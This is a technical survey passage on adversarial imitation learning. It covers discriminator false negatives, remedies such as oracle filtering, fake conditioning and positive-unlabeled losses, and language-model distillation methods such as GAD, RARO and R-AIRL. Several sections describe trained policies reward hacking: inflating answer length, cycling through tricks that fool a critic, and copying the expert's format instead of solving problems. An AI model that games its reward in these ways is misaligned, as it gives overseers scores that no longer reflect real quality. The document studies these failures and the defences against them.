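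Failures can receive more reward than successes if the discriminator relies on an incidental feature, meaning one that differs between the demonstrations and the policy's rollouts without determining success. Suppose a robot moves fast in 90% of the demonstrations, 20% of the policy's successful rollouts and 60% of its failures. When the policy succeeds 10% of the time ($s = 0.1$), a classifier that uses only success distinguishes demonstrations from policy rollouts with 95% accuracy, and one that uses only speed does so with 67% accuracy. At $s = 0.9$ the figures are 55% and 83%, so speed is the better clue. A discriminator that uses only speed then gives fast rollouts a reward of 1.56 and slow ones 0.12. On average, failures receive 0.98 and successes 0.41, so training pushes the policy to move fast and fail more often.

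A discriminator that used both features perfectly would still give failed rollouts no reward, because no demonstration fails. The reversal happens only if the discriminator has stopped using success to tell rollouts from demonstrations.

### Memorised blocks

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) describes discriminators that relied on incidental features in simulated robot tasks. In one task, an arm had to lift a red cube, and the discriminator learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. Adding two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, made GAIL fail. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration.

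Their first remedy keeps successes out of the negatives by ending an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This helped on easier tasks, but with the extra blocks the policy still earned only about 30 of a possible 200 points. The discriminator scored 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. The policy did much better when its training episodes started from the block positions in the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer tell the two apart by memorising those positions.

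The second remedy, TRAIL, also uses the first ten frames of demonstrations and rollouts, when the arm has done little or nothing towards the task. If the discriminator can tell the demonstration frames from the rollout frames this early, it must be using something irrelevant, so training reverses its loss on them. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 points when the images were also randomly distorted, and about 10 when they weren't. It can't remove incidental differences that only appear later in the episode.

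### Measuring the damage

These experiments don't separate the effect of false negatives from that of other causes of overfitting. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) tested this effect directly in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator read the instruction and the whole trajectory, and the policy received its reward only at the end.

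The test, called oracle filtering, uses the environment's true reward to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negatives. The rest of GAIL stays the same, and the policy never receives the true reward directly. Oracle filtering is useful only as a diagnostic, since anyone with access to the true reward could train the policy on it.

Behavioural cloning needed between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations to pass 99% success, depending on the task. The researchers then repeated the training with an eighth and a sixty-fourth of that number. The table gives success rates in per cent for the smallest sets, averaged over three runs. Its last three rows show a remedy that needs no true reward.

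| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Fake conditioning | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Fake conditioning and done detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Fake conditioning and blank conditioning | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |

Removing the successful rollouts nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on GoToLocal, where the agent has to reach a named object. Even with the full set of demonstrations, plain GAIL stayed below 99% on all three tasks. Żołna and colleagues write that filtering solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations, but they report only 93.1% on PutNextLocal with that many demonstrations. False negatives caused much, but not all, of GAIL's difficulty there.

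### Pairing rollouts with the wrong instruction

Fake conditioning relies on success being dependent on the instruction. A trajectory that puts the green ball next to the red key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was "go to the yellow box". In the version shown in the table, the negatives are the policy's rollouts, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong instruction, and the positives are demonstrations with their correct instructions. Few of these negatives are successes, however good the policy gets.

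This creates two new problems. The discriminator never trains on rollouts paired with the instruction the policy was following, so its scores for them may be inaccurate, and the policy can exploit the errors. Some false pairings are also obvious from the first frame, for example when the instruction names an object that isn't in the room, so the discriminator can identify them without using any information about what the agent did.

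Żołna and colleagues therefore trained additional discriminators and averaged their rewards with the main discriminator's. The done detector learns to distinguish complete demonstrations from unfinished ones. Both come with the correct instruction, so it has to rely on whether the agent has reached the goal. It uses no rollouts, so it has no false negatives. Blank conditioning trains a discriminator on demonstrations and rollouts with the instruction hidden, to keep the policy's behaviour generally similar to the expert's. This reintroduces false negatives, to which the researchers attribute its mixed results.

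Another version avoids false negatives by taking its negatives from demonstrations paired with wrong instructions instead of from rollouts. With the full set of demonstrations for PutNextLocal, it reached only 53.1%, against 94.9% for plain GAIL, apparently because the policy exploited the discriminator. Adding the done detector raised it to 99.6%.

The results also depended on letting the agent end an episode with a "done" action. With an eighth of the demonstrations, removing this action cut the best method's success rate on PutNextLocal from 99.6% to 15.9%. Fake conditioning also needs many possible instructions, so for a single task, the researchers had to train on a larger family of tasks that included it.

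### Discarding the highest-scoring negatives

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduces AGILE, a method that uses the discriminator itself to find likely false negatives. AGILE also trains an agent to follow instructions in a grid world, but its expert data are finished arrangements of blocks instead of trajectories. The policy earns a reward of 1 in any state with $D > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. This threshold makes false negatives especially harmful. In the small case above, $D$ for a success is only 0.526 at $s = 0.9$, so a small error would push it below the threshold and reduce the reward to 0.

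Before each discriminator update, AGILE ranks a batch of the policy's states by their current scores, discards the highest-scoring ones and uses the rest as negatives. The share it keeps, $\rho$, is called the anticipated negative rate, and $\rho = 100\%$ means no filtering. The agent did best at $\rho = 25\%$, completing 99.5% of its tasks. With larger values, training started faster, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. Values that are too small remove the most informative negatives.

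This filter's weakness is that it relies on the discriminator, the model it is meant to correct. If the discriminator gives a type of failure a high score, the filter tends to remove the examples that would lower that score. This did not prevent learning in these experiments. Between 20% and 50% of the rewards were mistaken during the first 20 million steps, and Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistaken rewards helped the policy start learning.

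### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil left individual rollouts unlabelled and treated them as a mixture of successes and failures, in which the share of successes is $\eta$, the positive class prior. The demonstrations are a sample of successes. Positive-unlabeled learning is a set of methods for training a classifier on such data.

Nobody has a separate sample of failures, but their average loss can be worked out by subtraction. Let $\hat R^1$ be the discriminator's average loss on a dataset if every example counts as a success, and $\hat R^0$ its average loss if every example counts as a failure. With the usual logistic loss these are averages of $-\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$. On the rollouts $U$, $\hat R^0$ is a weighted average: $\eta$ times its value on successes plus $1-\eta$ times its value on failures. The demonstrations $E$ provide an estimate of the value on successes,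 so subtracting $\eta \hat R^0(E)$ leaves the part due to failures. The full loss is

$$\eta \hat R^1(E) + \max\left(-\beta,\; \hat R^0(U) - \eta \hat R^0(E)\right)$$

The first term raises the scores of demonstrations. In the second, $\hat R^0(U)$ lowers the scores of all rollouts, and $-\eta \hat R^0(E)$ raises the scores of behaviour like the expert's to compensate for the successful rollouts included in $U$. The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a neural network can push this estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. The maximum removes any benefit from pushing it below $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small allowance for noise.

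In the small case, if $\eta$ equals $s$, the best discriminator gives every success a score of 1 and every failure a score of 0, however good the policy is. More generally, the best score is $\eta$ times the density ratio of demonstrations to rollouts. GAIL's best score rises with the same ratio, so a perfect discriminator would rank outputs in the same order under either loss. The practical difference is how much a discriminator gains by memorising the demonstrations. At $s = 0.9$, the best discriminator based on success has a GAIL loss of 1.31, while one that has memorised the demonstrations can reach zero. Under the positive-unlabeled loss with $\beta = 0$, both can reach zero, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises memorising, and Xu and Denil acknowledge that which rollouts are treated as successes depends on the classifier's built-in tendencies.

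The method also depends on $\eta$. If it is too low, the best score for a success is only $\eta/s$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a policy that always succeeds, that is 0.5, the same as in GAIL. If $\eta$ is too high, the subtraction removes too much, and the discriminator can give failures high scores without penalty as long as the demonstrations score high enough. In Xu and Denil's robot-arm lifting task, low values made the discriminator classify everything as failure, high values made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best. The correct $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed and chose it by trial, which requires some way of measuring real success.

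On an easy walking task, all the methods came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation failed from the start. GAIL with distorted images learned, but the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and came close to the expert. The positive-unlabeled version also clearly beat GAIL at stacking cubes, though it did not master the task. During lifting, GAIL's discriminator gradually stopped classifying new demonstrations as successes, while the positive-unlabeled one classified them all as successes and still rejected known failures.

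A larger comparison found a more limited benefit from the positive-unlabeled loss. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was the best regulariser overall. The positive-unlabeled loss did better only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Those two tasks are arguably more relevant, because the other eight used demonstrations from trained agents, and human demonstrations seemed easier to overfit.

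### Answers as good as the reference

A language model's answer can be as good as a human's without resembling it. Its wording and layout can reveal the source, much as the blocks did. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, expected this problem when the demonstrations come from people or a stronger model. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the demonstrations and used its answers as the positives, with the original model's answers as the negatives. This made the two classes more alike in style. A reward model trained on these classes was better at picking the best of several answers than those trained on the demonstrations directly. The reward model was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps training against it.

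Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, measured the gap between recognising an answer's source and judging its quality. Their discriminator used eight features, including length, topic and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. For answers written for children, it scored a demonstration above a model's answer 91% of the time. But its top choice from 16 of that model's answers beat a random one in only 62.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. For answers written for adults, the figures were 83% and 54.1%. The researchers think the 16 answers were often too similar for selection to help much.

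Some of the remedies from grid worlds and robotics transfer better than others. If a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can filter correct rollouts out of the negatives, as the oracle did. Fake conditioning looks less promising, because the discriminator can easily reject an answer about buses paired with a request for a proof by topic alone. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies the positive-unlabeled approach to preference training, but a single $\eta$ would fit badly where a model answers some prompts correctly almost every time and others hardly ever. RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, instead lets the discriminator label two answers a tie.

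The reference answers can also be poor. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) reverses the roles for this case, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the policy's rollouts as the labelled class. Both approaches assume that one of the two classes has reliable labels. In chat data, the reference answers and the model's answers both vary in quality, so often neither class has reliable labels.

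## How policies exploit a discriminator, and what new negatives do about it

A discriminator that scores good rollouts too low slows the policy's learning. Scoring bad rollouts too high can do more damage, because training makes high-scoring rollouts more common even when the scores are wrong. The policy can then raise its learned score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The usual defence is to keep drawing new negatives from the policy. When the policy starts producing rollouts that are scored too high, they appear among the negatives, and the discriminator learns to score them lower.

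### Training against a frozen classifier

A classifier's training examples do little to determine its scores for inputs very unlike them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, and that optimising a policy against such a model amplifies its errors.

This can happen quickly. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, and a frozen classifier scores them 1. The rest are bad, and the classifier scores them 0, except for 0.1% of all answers, which it mistakenly scores 2. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^r$, where $r$ is its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the KL-penalised update used earlier, with $\beta = 1$ and the previous round's policy as the reference.

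| | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 10% | 61% | 39% | 3% |
| Mis-scored bad answers | 0.1% | 12% | 58% | 97% |
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 1.97 |

Training helps for three rounds, and then the mis-scored answers displace the good ones. The average score rises throughout, so the problem doesn't show up in it. A check of the classifier on the starting model's answers could easily have missed a flaw that affected one answer in a thousand. If someone retrained the classifier after round 5 with the model's current answers as negatives, the mis-scored answers would make up 58% of the negatives and none of the positives, so their score would fall sharply.

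*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared a fixed classifier with one that keeps learning from the policy's behavior. The paper's method, VICE, adapts AIRL to cases where people can show what a finished task looks like but not how to do it. The positives are examples of success, such as images of an object in the right place. In each round, the policy acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the success examples from the states and actions recorded in that round, and the policy trains with the classifier's log-odds as its reward. The fixed classifier learned from the same kind of success examples, but its negatives came from a policy that acted at random.

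The table shows how far from the goal each method finished, averaged over five runs. In the maze task, a point had to reach a goal. In the ant task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal, and in the pusher task, a robot arm had to push an object to one. The last column is for agents that received a reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
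|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures are for an objective that requires the agent to be at the goal at every step. When the agent only had to reach the goal once, the ant trained on the fixed classifier finished 3.93 from the goal on average, after starting 3 metres away. VICE outperformed the true success signal on two tasks, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its learned reward guiding the agent before it reached the goal.

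The comparison favours VICE somewhat. A random policy rarely gets near the goal, so its negatives gave the fixed classifier little training in telling successes from near misses. A fixed classifier with better negatives would have been a harder test. VICE also builds the policy's probabilities into the discriminator, as AIRL does. The results support taking negatives from the policy, but they don't separate the benefit of fresh negatives from the effects of these other differences.

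### A flaw that new negatives don't fix

Some exploits come from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and an agent gets no reward after an episode ends. The agent can therefore collect more reward by prolonging the episode, which researchers call survival bias.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. If the negatives come from this looping agent, the best possible discriminator gives these scores:

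| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the looping route earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the step backwards as something the expert never does, but it can't give a reward below zero. New negatives don't help, because the discriminator has already learned from the looping agent's behaviour.

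Another common reward, $\log D$, has the opposite bias. It is never positive, so an agent can gain by ending the episode early. This suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, but a simulated walker may learn to fall over if falling ends the episode. AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so rewards are mostly negative at first and agents again tend to end episodes early. These biases also make results harder to interpret, because Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward formula that happens to suit a task can produce good performance even without expert demonstrations.

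Their solution is to treat the end of an episode as a state that continues indefinitely and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert reaches that state and the policy doesn't, the state earns a high reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this can still fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task.

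A similar problem can arise in language models, where every extra token can add reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) averages the token rewards over the whole response, so a response doesn't earn more just for being longer.

### A discriminator that trains alongside a language model

Scoring each response once also removes the automatic gain from length, but a policy can still learn to write too much if the discriminator mistakenly favours long answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed this with a frozen discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They wanted to train a student model to imitate a larger teacher model when only the teacher's text was available. Unlike the standard approach, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, their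 method trains the student on its own output. They call it generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a single score. Both models first go through a warm-up, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's. GAD then repeats three steps:

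1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and the student trains on these scores with GRPO.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs, each with the teacher's answer as the positive and one of the student's as the negative, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers against its own, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good. On prompts from the same source as the training data, the largest student scored 50.0 at the start, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. On other prompt sets, supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered the students' scores, while GAD generally raised them. In almost all comparisons by human graders, GAD's answers won more than half the time and lost less than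 30% of the time.

To test whether the discriminator needed to keep learning, Ye and colleagues trained one for two epochs on answers from a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student's answers became far too long, reaching 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator kept training, the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

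The frozen discriminator had learned only from a student at one stage of training, so it had probably seen few very long answers. Once the student began to produce them, a discriminator still in training could learn that the teacher didn't write like that, but the frozen one couldn't. The KL penalty did little to restrain the student because its weight was only 0.001. A stronger penalty might have delayed the problem, but it would also have limited how much the student could learn.

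Training a scorer on difficult examples before freezing it can also make it harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on adversarial inputs, then used them to train two Llama models. The resulting policies tended to stay closer to the reference policy than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The scorer can serve as an anchor because it stays fixed while the policy trains, but its earlier training has to cover the errors that the policy will find.

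GAD also depends on keeping the two models evenly matched. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. A more capable discriminator may tell the two sources apart too easily, which doesn't necessarily help the student improve.

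### When the discriminator forgets

A discriminator that learns only from the latest rollouts can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues describe a student that shifts from making up answers to refusing to answer. The negatives are then mostly refusals, so the discriminator gets little training on made-up answers, even though the student could start producing them again.

Their method, persistent negatives, keeps a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The student still trains only on new answers. Older comparisons replace newer ones in the batch, so the discriminator gets no extra training. As the two-response example showed, this mixing can shrink the reward gap between answers, so the reward depends less on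 the student's current answers.

The pool also limits how much the discriminator can forget. Half of its loss comes from old comparisons, so the total can't fall below half the average loss on them, and the discriminator has to keep scoring them well to get a low total. But old comparisons also bias the reward towards earlier versions of the student. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the square of the bias it adds. They assume this condition holds, but whether it does will depend on the training run.

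They compared the method with GAD on one Qwen and one Llama student, using three random seeds for each. Three language models judged the answers to four sets of prompts. Averaged over the prompt sets, persistent negatives scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD, depending on the student and the judge. All 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set showed a gain, but many share the same prompts and answers, so they aren't 24 independent tests.

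The evidence that the discriminator became steadier comes from a single run of 748 updates. Before each update, the researchers measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's:

| | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

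An accuracy below 0.5 means that the discriminator scored the student's answer above the teacher's more than half the time. The six cases may be brief episodes of exploitation, but they could also be noise, and they make up less than 1% of the measurements. On average, the discriminator could still usually distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, so neither student came close to matching its teacher. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so the figures describe each pair of models and don't isolate the effect on the discriminator.

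Stored negatives can also reduce how often a robot has to act in its environment. Kostrikov and colleagues used them to cut the number of actions needed by a factor of about 10 on average, with a discriminator that learned from all the behaviour recorded during training. Strictly, each old example should carry a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate, and the method worked well without them.

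### A critic that can declare a tie

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, shows what can happen when a discriminator forgets. A single language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic receives that answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0 if the critic picks correctly. In the mathematics experiments, a tie earned the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. To maximise its reward, the critic should therefore declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, the policy then gets a steady reward instead of one that depends on the critic's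 guess.

RARO uses only questions and expert answers, with no program to check the policy's work. The table compares it with supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers, and with reinforcement learning from a program that checks answers. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath contains a broad range of mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Answer checker |
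|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

A learned critic came close to an exact checker on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, but the gap was wider on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. RARO was also used to train models to write poems, which no program can grade. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the human original 25.0% of the time after RARO training, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

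The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the smaller model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before deciding | 35.9% |
| No stored answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points due to the choice of test questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Removing the stored answers had the largest effect and lowered accuracy to about the level of supervised fine-tuning.

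In the full method, half of the critic's training examples come from a store of all earlier answers. Without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues concluded that the policy was cycling through tricks. Once the critic learned to reject one trick, the policy moved on to another, and by the time the first trick returned, the critic had forgotten it. The critic eventually output a tie every time. Every answer then received the same reward, which gave GRPO no signal to learn from.

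A critic that didn't reason before deciding also ended up declaring only ties, so its decisions no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones and the policy stopped learning. Ties are useful only if the critic can still recognise when one answer is better. In the full method, about 70% of the critic's decisions were ties after 150 steps, which left enough clear preferences for the policy to improve.

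Stored answers didn't remove all the instability. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic still oscillated. Performance on validation prompts also oscillated, although it rose overall. The researchers suggest that some of this might reflect real ambiguity, since poems in different styles can be equally good.

### Comparing the stabilisers

Fanconi and colleagues combine several of these measures in R-AIRL, a version of AIRL for language models that write out their reasoning. Their discriminator scores individual tokens, and the policy trains on the average of those scores. The discriminator also learns from stored reasoning and gets three updates for each policy update so that it can keep up with the policy.

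| Method | Old rollouts used by the discriminator | Other stabilisers | Effect of the old rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | None | Warm-up for both models | Not applicable |
| Persistent negatives | About 16 steps' worth | Warm-up for both models | Gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD |
| RARO | All earlier answers | Paired answers, ties, critic reasoning, shared model | 41.3% accuracy with them, 35.4% without |
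| R-AIRL | The 50 most recent batches | Discriminator warm-up, extra discriminator updates, limits on rewards | Not tested separately |

Keeping rollouts for longer protects against tricks that the policy returns to much later, but it also makes the negatives less like the current policy. In the earlier two-response example, old negatives that were never replaced pushed the policy past the expert. RARO keeps everything and still benefits, perhaps because its critic can judge whether an answer is correct without relying on how often the policy writes it. Nobody has compared these memory lengths within a single method, so the results don't show which is best.

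Changing the labels had a larger effect in R-AIRL than limiting the size of its rewards. The method counts a policy's reasoning as positive if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The negatives are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with inserted errors. On school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, labelling by source alone gave 31% accuracy, and labelling by final answer raised it to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. With the inserted errors as well, it reached 0.54, and the correlation between reward and correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

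Without this change, the policy could get more reward by copying the expert's format than by solving the problem. This is reward hacking, but it is also a result of false negatives. More rollouts labelled the same way would not have fixed this, because formatting would still have helped to identify the source. By contrast, removing the limits on rewards made no clear difference. Accuracy was 58% without limits and between 52% and 58% with various limits.

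### How well do these experiments rule out hacking?

GAD's discriminator clearly did better when it kept training, but the experiment can't support a claim as broad as "no sign of reward hacking". The failure with the frozen version was easy to see because the student's answers became so long. A student could also exploit the discriminator through tone, formatting or unwarranted confidence, without writing unusually long answers.

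For each model, the researchers also reported only the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. This is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it can exclude versions in which hacking has begun. Even the selected versions wrote longer answers than the teacher. On the main test set, the largest student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. The student scored slightly higher than the teacher, which may partly reflect GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers. The human comparisons are better evidence that the answers improved, but they cover only the selected versions.

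Mathematics offers a stricter test because a program that isn't used in training can check the answers. RARO's accuracy on DeepMath and Countdown is therefore stronger evidence that its policy was learning more than how to fool the critic. But the researchers reported the version with the best validation performance, so we can infer little from the final figures about what would happen if training continued.

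R-AIRL shows that the discriminator's accuracy is hard to interpret, because accuracy near 50% could mean either that the policy has matched the expert or that it has learned to fool the discriminator. Fanconi and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out questions alongside the reward, and found that the reward sometimes rose without a lasting improvement in the answers, more often when the discriminator scored every token. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% when the discriminator trained only on the last token of each response, but 38.4% when it trained on every token. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1%.

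The discriminator from the 38.4% run was still useful for choosing between answers. When it selected the best of 16 answers from the same model, accuracy rose to 55.7%. A discriminator can therefore rank a model's existing answers fairly well and still be a poor target for training, so testing it on ordinary answers doesn't show whether a policy trained against it will exploit it.

### Written criteria

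A person can't easily spot an exploit from a single score. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the score with a rubric, a list of criteria in plain text. For each problem, a language model reads four answers from the teacher and eight from the student, and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria based on the differences. A model then checks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers or being told whose answer it is checking. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

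In one example, an equation has no solution because one side is always odd and the other must be even. One student answer got some of the algebra right but didn't fully prove that no solution exists. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. An ordinary judge scored them 0.70 and 0.55. With the rubric, they scored 0.77 and 0.23, and all of the guess's points came from the criterion for giving an explicit final answer. If a student started earning rewards by guessing, someone reading the rubric results could see which criterion to change.

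On a set of competition mathematics answers, a correct answer had a 90% chance of getting a higher rubric score than an incorrect one. It had only a 35% chance of getting a higher probability from a teacher model, which is worse than random guessing. Rubric scores and accuracy also rose together during training.

The same work also tested GAD on competition problems, where it did less well than its chat results might suggest. The student's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 24.2% to 27.5% with GAD, 62.5% with an ordinary judge and 65.0% with rubrics. Most of the improvement over GAD therefore came from having a capable model grade the answers, and the rubrics added less. The discriminator's judgment of whether text came from the teacher or the student seems to have been a weak guide to whether the mathematics was right.

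Written criteria make some exploits easier to find, but the model that checks answers against them can still make mistakes. A student might learn to write a convincing but incorrect argument that meets the criterion for logical coherence. The rubrics also change with each problem and with the student's latest answers, so a person could read only a sample of them. Hong and colleagues tested how well rubrics track correctness, but that doesn't show whether a reader would notice a policy exploiting them.

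Explanations written after a decision may be less useful than criteria written before it. RARO's critic explains its choices in ordinary language, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract stable standards from these explanations. The critic could choose very different answers at different points in training.

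## What lowering the probability of a model's own text does

A discriminator learns from negative examples and passes the result to the policy as a reward. DPO and GRPO directly lower the probability that the policy gives to negative examples. That probability moves to other outputs, and the loss doesn't specify which ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the same kind of update appears in machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular material.

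### One step on three responses

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. To lower the log-probability of one option $y$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

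The penalised logit falls and all the others rise, but the logits of probable options rise more than those of improbable ones.

Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three responses, each with its own logit. The table shows how one step with $\eta = 1$ changes these probabilities and their entropy, or spread.

| Penalised response | First | Second | Third | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
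| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| First | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Penalising the first response spreads the probability out, while penalising the third concentrates it. In the latter case, the second response also loses probability even though its logit rises by 0.3, because the first response's logit rises by 0.6.

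For small steps, the log-probability of any response $i$ other than the penalised one changes by

$$\eta\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum, 0.46 in this example, is also the average probability of a response sampled from the policy. Lowering the probability of a negative that is more probable than this average therefore raises the probability of every other response. If the negative is less probable than the average, some other responses can become less probable too, starting with the rarest.

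If training penalised every fresh rollout equally, regardless of quality, the changes to the logits would cancel on average. Weighting the last three rows by how often the policy produces each response gives an average logit change of zero and average probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. A policy's own outputs therefore give training no direction unless something selects among them or contrasts them with positive examples.

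### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of the most probable other option. Whether the remaining probabilities rise or fall depends on the distribution. Squeezing gets worse when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised option is unlikely.

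Next-token distributions are often very peaked. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others share the remainder equally. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ against one of the rare tokens lowers the probability of each of the other 99 by about 8%. The same step against the dominant token raises the probability of each rare token by about 1%.

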